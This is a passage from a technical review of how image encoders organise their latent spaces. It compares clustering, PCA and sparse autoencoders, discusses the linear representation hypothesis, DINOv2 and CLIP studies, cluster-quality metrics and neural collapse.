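A sparse autoencoder is a small network. An encoder computes a row of Z from the representation and keeps only the row's largest entries, and a decoder multiplies the result by D. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the error. The dictionary usually has many more atoms than the latent space has dimensions.

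A method's constraint largely determines the form of its answer, and a small error doesn't prove that the constraint suits the data. For the six points A to F, k-means with two centres leaves an error of 8. PCA with a single atom, applied after subtracting the mean, leaves an error of 2, because all six points lie close to a diagonal line. PCA has the smaller error even though the points form two clusters, because it records a precise coordinate for each point, while k-means records only which of two groups each point belongs to.

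An SAE can mislead in a similar way. If it can use only one atom for each image on the turntable ring, four evenly spaced atoms leave errors of up to 0.71 of the ring's radius, and twelve reduce the maximum error to 0.26. The training objective therefore favours many atoms, each covering an arc, and an analyst who counted each atom as a separate attribute would report twelve attributes instead of one.

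### Ten attributes and 1,024 groups

k-means has the opposite problem when attributes are stored as directions. Suppose each photograph has ten independent yes/no attributes, such as dark or light, indoors or outdoors, wet or dry. Each attribute adds its own vector when the answer is yes, and the ten vectors are at right angles. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and they form the corners of a ten-dimensional box. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) describes the same layout for attributes with more than two values, where the points form a regular grid.

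Running k-means with ten clusters will not recover ten attributes, because k-means puts each image into exactly one cluster, whereas each image has a value for all ten attributes. The clusters it finds depend on variance. An attribute that moves an image's point in latent space by a distance s and is present in a share p of the images contributes s²p(1 − p) to the total variance. Suppose every attribute is present in half the images, with s = 6 for light, 5 for indoors or outdoors, 4 for the camera and 1 for each of the other seven.

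With two clusters, the lowest-error split is by light. With eight, the best clusters are the combinations of light, setting and camera, such as "dark, indoors, first camera", and they account for 77/84, or 92 per cent, of the variance. With ten, the best k-means solution keeps those eight groups and splits two of them in half by a minor attribute, possibly a different one in each. The clusters therefore reveal almost nothing about the seven minor attributes. Using 1,024 clusters, one for each combination of attributes, would not help much either, because the engineer's 2,000 photographs would average only about two per cluster.

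A rare attribute can contribute little even when its spacing is large. If s = 6 but only 1 image in 100 has the attribute, it contributes 0.36, no more than an evenly split attribute with s = 1.2. The attribute with the largest spacing may also have no effect on the output, like daylight in the four-point pedestrian example.

The other methods do better here, but not perfectly. PCA recovers the three strong attributes as separate directions. The seven minor ones have equal variance, so any rotation of their axes fits equally well and PCA will probably return mixtures of them. An SAE can in principle give each attribute its own atom, but an average image has five attributes, so a limit of two or three active entries would favor merging attributes that occur together.

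### The case for directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the view that neural networks generally store attributes of the input as directions in activation space. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the phrase goes back at least to a 1976 paper on how people picture numbers along a line, and Elhage and colleagues popularised its present meaning in 2022.

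A related idea, superposition, explains how a layer could store more attributes than it has dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions can hold only 768 directions that are exactly at right angles to each other, but it can hold far more that are nearly so. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed an arrangement of 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions in which no two had a cosine similarity above 0.066 in absolute value, so every pair was within four degrees of a right angle.

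Superposition causes interference between attributes. To read one attribute, a later layer can take the dot product of the representation with that attribute's direction, but the result also includes a little of every other attribute present. For random directions in 768 dimensions, the typical overlap is 1/√768 ≈ 0.036. If eight attributes are present with strength 1, the other seven add an error of about √7 × 0.036 ≈ 0.1 to a signal of 1. If 16,000 are present, the error is about 4.6, more than four times the signal. Superposition therefore works only if few attributes are present at once, which is why SAEs limit the number of active entries.

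Most of the evidence for directions comes from linear probes, which have the weakness already described. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues used a different test in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023). They studied an early layer of a ResNet50, a standard image classifier. For each direction, they found the five images that activated it most and used a second network to measure how similar those images were. Directions found by k-means scored higher than the layer's 256 individual units and directions found by PCA, non-negative factorisation or a small SAE. This fits superposition, since the meaningful directions did not coincide with single units. The test probably favours k-means, though, because a cluster's centre points towards a group of images that the network already places together.

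Their result also shows that clustering can find directions. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) develop this approach in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*. They distinguish an attribute's encoding direction, in which the attribute moves the points, from its decoding direction, which is the filter that reads the attribute back. Suppose one attribute adds a × (1, 0) and another adds b × (1, 1), so that the representation is (a + b, b). The filter that recovers a is (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from the direction in which a moves the points. Because clusters reflect encoding directions and probes learn decoding directions, the two methods can give different directions for the same attribute without either being wrong.

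Rescaling a layer also gives a reason to expect directions to be more basic than clusters. If we stretch one of the minor axes of the ten-attribute layer tenfold and divide the matching weights in the next layer by ten, the network's outputs stay exactly the same and every attribute still has its direction, but k-means now splits the images by the formerly minor attribute. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the general point that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. If the stretched and unstretched layers are treated as the same, k-means clusters can't be a property of the network.

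### What the DINOv2 study found

Fel and colleagues started from the linear hypothesis and looked for places where it fails. They studied a mid-sized version of DINOv2, which turns each image into 261 vectors called tokens. Of these, 256 are for patches of the image, one is a class token, and four are registers, which are extra tokens for information about the whole image. They trained an SAE with 32,000 atoms and eight active entries per token on the tokens of 1.4 million photographs. It explained more than 88 per cent of the variance.

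Some of the atoms look like the attributes that the hypothesis predicts, although they can be hard to name. Fel and colleagues call one kind "Elsewhere" concepts. For example, one such atom is active everywhere in a picture except on the rabbit, but only if the picture contains a rabbit. A person looking at where the atom is active would name it after the grass, but when the researchers masked parts of the image, they found that the rabbit mattered most. Hundreds of other atoms were active only on the registers and responded to properties of the whole scene, such as illumination and motion blur. Researchers who keep only the class token may therefore miss some of what DINOv2 stores about lighting.

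The dictionary as a whole departed from the ideal of nearly perpendicular directions in several ways:

- Many atoms were more closely aligned than random vectors would be, especially those that matter for the same task, such as finding object boundaries.
- Some pairs pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, such as white shirts and black shirts.
- Three atoms were active across the whole dataset and recorded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom, so not everything is sparse.
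- The subspace that stores a patch's position shrank with depth. A linear probe could read the exact position up to layer 8, but by the last layers only a two-dimensional sheet remained.

These findings count against the strict hypothesis to different degrees. Opposite pairs are almost unavoidable in this SAE because its entries cannot be negative, so an axis with two poles needs two atoms. The alignment could come partly from the training objective, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge, because extra atoms reduce the squared error most where the data vary most. The position sheet is stronger evidence against the hypothesis, because it is a continuous surface that stores an attribute of every patch, and a method based on a few active atoms is poorly suited to describing it.

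Atoms that were often active together were only weakly similar in direction (a correlation of 0.28), and their joint activity showed no clear clusters. So the attributes do not form distinct groups, even in this dictionary of 32,000 atoms.

### Mixtures of prototypes

Fel and colleagues propose an alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis, in which each token is a sum of a few mixtures. Each mixture is a weighted average of prototypes from one set, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. One set might contain kinds of animal and another positions in the image. For example, the animal prototypes could be cat (0, 0) and rabbit (4, 0), and the position prototypes could be left (0, 0) and right (0, 2). A token that is three-quarters rabbit and halfway from left to right would then lie at (3, 0) + (0, 1) = (3, 1), and all possible tokens would fill a rectangle 4 units wide and 2 high.

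The picture has both regions and directions. The path from cat to rabbit is a straight line, as in the linear hypothesis, but it ends at the rabbit. The tokens form clusters at the four corners if the weights are nearly all-or-nothing, but fill the rectangle without clustering if the weights vary evenly.

The main argument for the hypothesis comes from how transformers work. An attention head, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens, outputs a weighted average of vectors. A layer adds up the outputs of several heads, which gives a sum of mixtures. Any attention block's output has this form, but later steps add it to the block's input and transform the result, so the final layer need not have the same shape. DINOv2's training compares images with 128,000 learned prototypes, so a prototype structure might be specific to models trained in this way.

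The measurements support the hypothesis less strongly than the argument does. Archetypal analysis with only ten archetypes per image rebuilt the tokens with less error than the SAE. But ten archetypes span at most nine dimensions, and PCA with nine components would do at least as well, so the result shows that the tokens of one image lie in few dimensions, but not that they are mixtures. In another test, straight lines between tokens quickly left the populated part of the space, while paths through neighbouring tokens stayed in it. But a sum of mixtures from fixed sets of prototypes contains every straight line between its points, so this result fits the hypothesis only if tokens fill just part of the available region or if different images use different sets, which the paper allows. The result would fit a curved surface equally well.

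Fel and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, note that it comes from one model, and present their hypothesis as a refinement of the linear one. They also prove that it is generally impossible to determine from a single layer's activations which sets of prototypes produced them. For example, the 4-by-2 rectangle could also come from three sets, two with widths of 1 and 3 and one with a height of 2.

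Later work has not settled the question. In *SEMASIA*, Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) collected representations from 1,697 vision models and described concepts as compact clusters whose centres serve as prototypes. Their detailed illustration uses t-SNE and UMAP plots of one model, and such plots can't establish how compact the clusters are in the full space. In the same plots, one axis separates cats from dogs and bears and another separates dogs from bears, as would be expected if the model stored these concepts as directions.

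Most results on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, come from studies that assume attributes are stored as directions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) searched for similar medical scans using only each scan's most active SAE atoms, and found that using more than about ten added little. This supports sparsity, but a mixture of a few prototypes would also be sparse. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) trained SAEs on both DINOv2 and DINOv3, and argues for looking for directions in "centroids" instead of activations. These centroids are vectors that summarise how the network behaves near a given input, not cluster centres. The paper reports that features found this way are less likely to be spurious. If that is right, some of the odd geometry in the DINOv2 dictionary may come from the SAE rather than the model.

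### Observations that would tell the forms apart

Controlled images can distinguish between these views, though reconstruction error can't. Suppose the engineer renders one street at fifty light levels from noon to midnight, with everything else fixed. If the layer stores light as clusters, the representation will stay near one place, jump, and stay near another. If it stores light as a direction, the representation will move steadily along a straight line. If it stores light as a curve, the representation will also move steadily, but its path will be longer than the straight-line distance between its ends. For a half circle, the path is 1.57 times as long.

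She can then repeat the test on other streets and compare the change from noon to midnight. Under the linear hypothesis, the change is the same vector every time. If light and content form separate clusters with no shared layout, the vectors will differ from street to street, as they did for the car and the pedestrian. Under the mixture hypothesis, the vectors will point the same way if the same prototypes are involved, but a street already dim at noon will move less because it starts closer to the "night" prototype.

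If a network stores attributes as directions, each new yes/no attribute doubles the number of possible groups, so the clusters should become smaller and less stable as the image collection becomes more varied. If it instead stores a single prototype for each kind of scene, images with new combinations of attributes should join existing clusters.

The views also differ on how far an edit can push a representation by adding more and more of an attribute's vector. There is no natural limit if the attribute is a direction, but a mixture can go no further than its prototype. Fel and colleagues suggest that this limit could explain why such edits often stop working, or backfire, when they are too strong. But many networks rescale their activations between layers, which also limits the effect of a large edit, so a plateau alone would not be evidence for prototypes over directions. A better test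 is whether strengthening one attribute weakens others in the same set. Prototype weights in a set sum to 1, so raising a token's rabbit weight must lower the other weights, such as cat, by the same total amount, whereas two independent directions can both increase.

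## When a cluster matches an attribute

An analyst who finds a group of images in a layer has to say what the images have in common, whether the layer stores attributes as separate regions, directions or curves. The second premise is that she gets this right. But a cluster can be "meaningful" in several senses. It may match labels that people have already given the images, such as the class names in ImageNet. Its images may share something that anyone looking at them can easily name. Or it may correspond to a factor that generated the images, such as the camera or the height of the sun.

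A cluster can match a factor that generated the pictures without matching anything visible or labelled. If two cameras process their pictures slightly differently, for example, the pictures can split by camera even though nobody can see the difference and few collections have a label for it. A name can also fit a cluster without describing what produced it. The engineer's names "day" and "night" fitted nearly every picture in her two groups, even in the version where the cameras had produced the gap.

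### Purity, AMI and ARI

Agreement with labels is the easiest of the three to measure. The purity of a cluster is the share of its images that have its most common label, and the purity of a whole clustering is the average purity of its clusters, weighted by size.

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) starts from how much an image's cluster tells us about its label:

I = Σ p(c, l) log [p(c, l) / (p(c) p(l))]

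where p(c, l) is the share of images that are in cluster c and carry label l. Some agreement arises by chance, so AMI subtracts E, the average value of I when we shuffle the labels at random among the images:

AMI = (I − E) / (½(H_c + H_l) − E)

H_c and H_l are the entropies of the clusters and the labels. For the adjusted Rand index (ARI), let R be the share of image pairs on which the clusters and the labels agree, meaning that the two images are together in both or apart in both, and let E_R be the average of R under shuffling. Then ARI = (R − E_R) / (1 − E_R). Both indices equal 1 for a perfect match and are close to 0 for a match no better than chance.

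Take 100 photographs of dogs, with 25 each of standing beagles, sitting beagles, standing Samoyeds and sitting Samoyeds.

| Clustering | Purity (breed / posture) | AMI (breed / posture) | ARI (breed / posture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, by posture | 50% / 100% | −0.01 / 1 | −0.01 / 1 |
| Four clusters, one for each combination | 100% / 100% | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.49 / 0.49 |
| 100 clusters of one image | 100% / 100% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

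The last row shows why purity alone is a poor guide. When every cluster has only one image, each is always pure, but AMI is zero because shuffling the labels doesn't change I, so I equals E. Purity also rises as clusters get smaller, even if they are random. If we divide the dogs at random into 20 groups of five, the average purity for breed is about 68 per cent.

AMI and ARI correct for chance, but not for attributes that tend to occur together. Suppose the collection has 45 standing beagles, 5 sitting beagles, 5 standing Samoyeds and 45 sitting Samoyeds. A split by posture alone has a purity of 90 per cent for breed, an AMI of 0.53 and an ARI of 0.64. Only the five sitting beagles and five standing Samoyeds show whether the clusters follow breed or posture.

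A good score may also have little to do with the network. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024) includes a comparison with clusters of raw images, made without a network. On handwritten digits, these clusters scored 54, and those from a network trained on labelled photographs scored 59. On ImageNet, the scores were 4 and 68. The network's score on digits therefore mostly reflects the fact that digits of the same kind have similar pixels, while its score on ImageNet depends much more on the network itself.

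### Several correct partitions

In the first row of the table, the clusters are sound even though their AMI with breed is about zero. An analyst with only breed labels would probably have called them noise. Images can be grouped correctly by any of their attributes, so a low score against one set of labels shows only that the clusters don't follow that attribute.

Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2023), in *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery*, built Clevr-4, a set of rendered scenes of simple objects. For each image, a program picks the shape, texture, colour and number of objects (one to ten) independently, with ten options for each. A clustering that matches one of these attributes perfectly therefore carries no information about the other three. The researchers ran k-means on the vectors from ten existing encoders, matched clusters to labels in the way that gave the highest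 accuracy, and measured the share of images labelled correctly. Guessing gives slightly more than 10 per cent.

| Encoder | Shape | Colour | Texture | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 98.1% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.8% |
| CLIP | 78.7% | 12.3% | 12.4% | 17.9% |
| MAE | 13.5% | 64.7% | 15.1% | 13.9% |

DINOv2's clusters match shape almost perfectly, while those of MAE, a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, barely match it. MAE's clusters match colour better than DINOv2's do. This doesn't show that DINOv2 discards colour, because k-means can miss an attribute that has only a small spread in the latent space.

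Nobody has a full list of the factors in natural photographs, but encoders seem to find groupings that the labels leave out. In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into 3,000 clusters with each of two encoders trained without labels, SeLa and MoCo. On a chance-corrected scale from 0 to 100 similar to AMI, the clusterings scored 41 and 37 against the ImageNet classes but 44 against each other. Some of the extra agreement could arise because both clusterings had 3,000 groups, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes. But SeLa also separated indoor volleyball from beach volleyball, and portraits of snow leopards from full-body views. ImageNet has one label for each pair, so both distinctions lower the clustering's score against its classes.

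### What SPEC found about CLIP and DINOv2

If two encoders can group the same photographs in different and equally correct ways, it helps to compare them directly. Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025), in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, describe a method called SPEC for finding images that one encoder groups and another does not. The vectors of two encoders may differ in length and have no axes in common, so SPEC compares similarities between images:

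1. Run both encoders on the same n images.
2. For each encoder, fill an n × n matrix K with the similarity of every pair of images, such as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between their vectors and σ is a chosen width.
3. Subtract one matrix from the other: Λ = (K₁ − K₂)/n.
4. Compute the eigenvectors of Λ with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every image, and the images with the largest numbers form a group that is tight in the first encoder and loose in the second.
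5. Look at those images and name what they share.

The 100 dogs, 25 of each combination, show why this works. Suppose the first encoder gives two dogs a similarity of 1 if they share a posture and 0 otherwise, and the second encoder does the same for breed. An entry of Λ is 0.01 for two dogs that share only posture, −0.01 for two that share only breed, and 0 for every other pair. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, 0.5, has the entry 0.1 for every standing dog and −0.1 for every sitting one. Subtracting the matrices in the opposite order gives the split by breed.

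Whatever the encoders have in common cancels in step 3, so SPEC shows only how they differ, and an attribute that dominates both would not appear in its output. Jalali and colleagues also prove that an eigenvector will concentrate on a group if the first encoder separates the group well, the second hardly groups it at all, and the eigenvalue stands out clearly. The standing dogs don't meet these demanding conditions, because the second encoder still groups the beagles together, but SPEC finds the right split anyway.

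The researchers applied SPEC to ImageWoof, a set of photographs of dog breeds taken from ImageNet. The groups specific to CLIP followed posture. In one, for example, dogs of different breeds were all standing. The groups specific to DINOv2 followed breed, whatever the posture. SPEC shows only contrasts between the encoders, so a separate analysis of each one provides important support. In that analysis, the eight leading clusters of CLIP followed posture, contact with people or the number of dogs, and those of DINOv2 followed breed alone.

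It would be a mistake to treat the names as established, however.

The researchers chose the two attributes, breed and posture, by looking at the top images, and they report no purity or AMI for either. ImageWoof comes with breed labels, so scoring breed would have taken almost no extra work, while posture would have needed new labels. The AMI that the paper does report compares SPEC's groups with k-means clusters in each encoder. This supports the claim that one encoder holds a group together more tightly than the other, but it doesn't show which attribute the group should be named after. The calculation also uses an approximation with random features. The researchers normally used 2,000 of these, but on a large set of everyday scenes they found inconsistent groups with 3,000 or fewer and clean ones at 6,000.

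Another of their experiments gives firmer evidence because they controlled the attribute. They printed words over photographs from ten ImageNet classes. CLIP clustered the images by the printed word, while DINOv2 clustered them by what the photograph showed.

Naming a group from its top images can also miss differences on images that a model is unsure about, as Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) report in *Representational Difference Explanations*. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, and compared an early version with 94 per cent accuracy to the final one with 98 per cent. Standard methods, including k-means and sparse autoencoders, failed to show the difference. With non-negative matrix factorisation, the top images for the two versions looked almost the same, because the versions differed on digits that the early one was unsure about, and such digits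 never rank at the top. SPEC partly avoids this problem because it ranks images by the difference between encoders, but its names still come from the clearest examples.

The dog result also shouldn't be generalised to all models trained with captions, because CLIP and DINOv2 differ in their training data as well as their objectives. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed the difference in data by training a CLIP model and a DINO model (DINOv2's predecessor) with the same architecture on the same 10 million images. They then looked for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other. CLIP paired images by object type and printed text, and DINO by colour and style. A linear classifier also identified bird species more accurately from CLIP's vectors (52 per cent) than from DINO's (43 per cent). The two studies agree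 about printed text, but nothing in the controlled comparison suggests that training on captions makes an encoder capture less about breeds or species.

### Clustering by a stated criterion

If several partitions are correct, a user may want to choose one. *Image Clustering Conditioned on Text Criteria* (Kwon, Park and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that lets the user do this by stating a criterion in words, such as the mood of the scene. A vision-language model, which combines a vision encoder with a language model, first describes each image according to that criterion. A second language model gives every description a short label, merges the labels into the requested number of group names, and assigns each description to one of them.

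The researchers tried this on 9,532 photographs of people doing things. The groups matched 77 per cent of the labels when the criterion was action, 82 per cent for location and 79 per cent for mood. SCAN, a clustering method that takes no instructions, matched 40, 36 and 25 per cent. There were four moods, so guessing would also match about 25 per cent if they were equally common.

These clusters mainly reflect the request, because the program assigns images by their descriptions and never measures a distance in the vision encoder's latent space. Changing one word of the criterion changes the groups even though the weights stay the same. In a test with 160 photographs of workers, the gap between the shares of men and women in the "craftsman" cluster fell from 27.2 to 4.4 per cent when the researchers added an instruction to ignore gender.

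The results still contain some information about the models. To describe a location correctly, the system usually needs some information about it from the vision encoder, though the language model can also guess a kitchen from the word "cooking". Results that differ from the request may be more informative. For example, nobody asked for a split by gender, so the original imbalance came from the models or the photographs.

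Later methods have the same general aim. *Interpretable Text-Guided Image Clustering via Iterative Search* (2025) also starts from a single plain-language query and needs no labels or predefined distance. *Universal Guideline-Driven Image Clustering via a Hybrid LLM Agent* (2026) accepts requests as specific as sorting athletic shoes by brand and intended activity. It turns the captions into vectors, which again creates a latent space, but the captions are written to fit the request. A gap between two brands in that space would therefore not show that the vision encoder separates them.

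A user can also state the criterion through examples. Vaze and colleagues labelled about a quarter of the Clevr-4 images, covering half of the categories, and trained networks to sort the rest. For colour, a network that started from DINOv2 reached 87 per cent accuracy, while a small network trained from scratch reached 97. For texture, the DINOv2 network did better, with 77 per cent against 58. An encoder's original bias towards some attributes can evidently persist even when it is trained on labels for a different one.

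### Names that fit random groups

People are good at finding themes, which weakens any claim that rests on a cluster's name. Suppose that each photograph in a collection is described by 50 independent yes/no attributes, each true of half the collection. If we pick nine photographs at random, the chance that at least eight of them agree on some attribute is about 86 per cent, so someone looking for a theme to name the group after will usually find a real one. But the chance that at least eight of nine new random photographs fit that name is only about 2 per cent.

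The same map can be described as grouping images by more than one attribute. Pandolfo and colleagues describe their t-SNE map of one encoder as having a cluster for each of seven source datasets, but also as bringing together flowers, large mammals and vehicles from different datasets. Both descriptions may be true of different parts of the map, but to tell which grouping is stronger, we would need to score both sets of labels in the full latent space.

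One control is to mix random groups of images with the real clusters. If people name the random groups just as easily and confidently, ease of naming is not evidence. They should also not know which encoder produced a group or what the researchers expect to find. Both controls would be just as useful when people name groups of a model's errors.

Testing on new images is the most informative control, and Laina and colleagues did this on a large scale. They showed people ten images from a cluster and then two new ones, only one of which belonged to it, and asked which fitted better. People would score 50 per cent on a random group, even if they had found a convincing theme in the ten examples. They chose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time at nearly all levels of purity, which here means an entropy-based measure of agreement with ImageNet labels, not the simple share defined above.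 This included clusters of middling purity, which match no single ImageNet class. People did worse only on the least pure clusters, scoring 72 per cent for SeLa and 90 for MoCo, and many of these clusters contained blurry or grainy pictures.

In a second version, people saw a short written description instead of the ten examples. Accuracy was between 94 and 99 per cent except for the least pure clusters, where it fell to 84 and 78 per cent. With the names of ImageNet classes, accuracy was 96 per cent.

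Accuracy with ten examples dropped to between 55 and 75 per cent when the second image, the wrong answer, came from the most similar cluster instead of a random one. With 3,000 clusters for 1,000 classes, many neighbouring clusters were probably fragments of one group. A name such as "dogs on grass" could pass the test against a random cluster and still apply equally well to a neighbouring one.

To test the ImageWoof result, one set of people could name a mixture of CLIP groups, DINOv2 groups and random groups, and another set could use those names to sort new photographs. If people could use "standing" to tell new members of a CLIP group from members of the nearest other group, the name would be a good one. But the group might still be held together by a different attribute that often occurs with standing. For example, standing dogs may be outdoors more often than sitting dogs, and only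 photographs of dogs standing indoors or sitting outdoors can show whether the group is based on posture or setting.

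## Grouping by object type

People most often interpret clusters by object type, which is also what most image classifiers are trained to predict. A cluster of dog photographs in such a network could therefore form because the photographs look alike, or because training pushed them together for sharing a label. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by changing the labels while keeping the images, and by training networks without labels.

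### Neural collapse

A classifier usually keeps training after it has stopped making mistakes on its training images. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. With two classes, the loss is about 0.13 if the correct class's score is 2 higher than the other's, and about 0.02 if it is 4 higher. The network classifies the image correctly in both cases, but widening the gap still lowers the loss.

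Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late phase. They trained 480 networks, using three architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven datasets that ranged from handwritten digits to ImageNet. Let h be an image's vector in the penultimate layer, μ_c the mean vector of class c, μ_G the mean over all images and C the number of classes. As training went on, they found four trends, which they call neural collapse:

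1. Variability collapse: the spread of each class around its mean shrinks towards zero, compared with the distances between class means.
2. Simplex arrangement: the vectors μ_c − μ_G approach the same length, and the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1).
3. Alignment: the weight vector that the head uses to score class c approaches a multiple of μ_c − μ_G, with the same multiple for every class.
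4. Nearest-mean decisions: the network increasingly picks the class whose mean is closest to h.

With three classes, the simplex is an equilateral triangle around the overall mean, and with four it is a regular tetrahedron. No arrangement with equal angles spreads the classes further apart. If C vectors of length 1 have the same cosine s between every pair, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)s. This can't be negative, so s can't be lower than −1/(C − 1). With 1,000 classes the limit is about −0.001, so the class means are almost at right angles to each other.

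In a simple example of alignment, three classes have means at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the head uses the same vectors as its weights. An image at the first mean scores 1 for its own class and −0.5 for each of the others. The head then uses exactly the directions that separate the classes, but this doesn't show whether a network uses other clusters in its last layer. Papyan and colleagues proved that alignment and nearest-mean decisions follow from the first two properties if the head is the best least-squares or widest-margin classifier for the collapsed vectors.

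A simplified model explains why the classes collapse. Suppose the training program could choose each image's vector freely instead of computing it from pixels, with a small penalty for long vectors. If two images of the same class have different vectors, moving both to the midpoint always lowers the sum of loss and penalty. For a fixed head, the loss is a convex function of the vector, so the move can't raise the two images' average loss, and it strictly lowers their average penalty. The best solution therefore gives every image in a class the same vector.

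This argument does not use the photographs. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) makes the same point about the whole family of simplified models and cites a supporting experiment with random labels. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites newer proofs for wide networks trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and for deep regularised ResNets and transformers.

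Papyan and colleagues measured the first three properties on training images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten object types, and found that the test images did not collapse. Yang and colleagues mention another study that found collapse on test images and even on new classes. The disagreement may be partly about degree, since test images can gather around their class means without their spread approaching zero. Either way, an analyst who clusters the training images may see much tighter classes than the network produces on new images.

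Tighter classes also don't reliably indicate a better model. Papyan and colleagues credit collapse with improving performance on new images, and in their experiments test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points during the late phase of training. But on ImageNet, the hardest of the seven datasets, test accuracy fell from 65.4 to 64.5 per cent for ResNet and from 65.0 to 62.4 per cent for DenseNet.

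### Subclasses inside a collapsed class

If all images of a class mapped to exactly the same point in the penultimate layer, that layer would retain only their class. Yang and colleagues tested this by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs with no common theme, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five new labels, and its vectors collapsed into five clusters in the simplex arrangement. But in separate t-SNE plots, each cluster split into two groups matching the original classes.

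They then ran k-means with two groups on each plot, which gave ten reconstructed labels, and trained a linear classifier to predict these labels from the original vectors. With each group matched to its best-fitting class, the classifier was right more than 93 per cent of the time on the CIFAR-10 test set, about as good as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The classifier worked in the full latent space and on new images, so the subclasses can't be an artefact of t-SNE.

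Both descriptions of the layer can be true because they concern different scales. Suppose the merged classes are 10 apart, while the two subclasses inside each are 0.1 apart and have a spread of 0.01. The subclasses are clearly distinct, since the gap between them is ten times their spread. But that gap adds only one ten-thousandth as much variance as the gap between two merged classes, so k-means with five groups will not separate the subclasses. An analyst who clusters the images of one class at a time can find divisions that clustering the whole collection would miss.

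The subclasses were still present in the ResNet-18 after 1,000 passes through the training data. They also appeared in DenseNet but not in VGG, and their strength depended on the learning rate and the weight decay. Yang and colleagues prove a related result for a small network with one hidden layer, trained on four Gaussian clouds that share two labels. Points from the same cloud end up much closer together than points from two clouds with the same label. The proof assumes fixed output weights, far more dimensions than data points and a set number of training steps, so it doesn't show that the subclasses would remain if training continued indefinitely.

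The merged classes were deliberately dissimilar, and subclasses separated less clearly when they resembled each other. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 natural superclasses, and Yang and colleagues trained a network on the 20 superclass labels. In the plots, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed but stood apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains, and crabs were mixed with lobsters. When the researchers assigned the 100 classes to 20 superclasses at random, the subclasses separated much better.

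### The BREEDS experiments

Nguyen and Kornblith measured the same effect on larger photographs. They used BREEDS, a version of the ImageNet hierarchy that groups classes only if they share some visual information, whereas umbrellas and roofs are grouped as coverings in the standard hierarchy. Their three datasets had 13, 17 and 26 superclasses, such as birds, furniture and wheeled vehicles, with four ImageNet classes in each. They trained networks on the superclass labels only, then clustered the validation images of each superclass separately and used AMI and purity to score how well the clusters recovered the four hidden subclasses.

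Recovery was poor, with adjusted mutual information (AMI) low but above zero in every layer. In a preliminary test on the penultimate layer of a VGG-16, the best clustering method had a purity of 36 to 38 per cent on the three datasets. Random grouping would reach about 31 per cent with four groups of 50 images, the number of validation images ImageNet has per class. The test probably understates what the network stores, because it used vectors that had not been rescaled and a layer that was not VGG-16's best.

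The researchers then took the dataset with 13 superclasses and randomly assigned its 52 subclasses to the labels, four to each. AMI rose substantially in both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with the largest increase near the end of the network. The images and the number of labels stayed the same, so the difference came from how the labels divided the images.

Nguyen and Kornblith suggest that networks find the simplest way to predict the label. A network can recognise birds by features that all four bird classes share, so it doesn't need to tell the classes apart. If one label covers a bird, a sofa, a truck and a guitar, these subclasses share almost no features, so the easiest solution may be to learn each one separately and combine them at the end. Clear subclusters can therefore be a sign that a label groups dissimilar things.

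AMI generally rose with depth. It peaked at the end of ResNet-50 and at the first of VGG-16's three fully connected layers. The researchers also trained linear probes to read the subclass from each layer. Probe accuracy rose almost steadily with depth, while AMI went up and down, even between neighbouring layers of the same block. This makes sense because a probe can use any direction that separates the subclasses, even if the differences along it are small, whereas clustering depends mainly on the largest differences. The best layer for reading an attribute with a probe may therefore be a poor one for discovering it by clustering.

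Batch normalisation and the choice of loss also affected the clusters. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations, moved VGG-16's peak to an earlier layer without raising it. Training ResNet-50 with squared error instead of cross-entropy left most layers unchanged but lowered AMI in the last few. The researchers suspect that squared error fits the training classes too closely. This would fit with neural collapse, since a loss that packs each class more tightly leaves less space between its subclasses.

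They also report that a vision transformer, ViT-B, clustered less well than ResNet-50 on both versions of the 13-label dataset, and less well than VGG-16 on the shuffled one. They present this as a comparison with ResNets that perform similarly, but their own figures for accuracy on the superclasses don't support that description:

| Network | Natural superclasses | Shuffled superclasses |
|---|---|---|
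| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 88.3% |
| VGG-16 | 86.3% | 76.5% |
| ViT-B | 81.3% | 72.6% |

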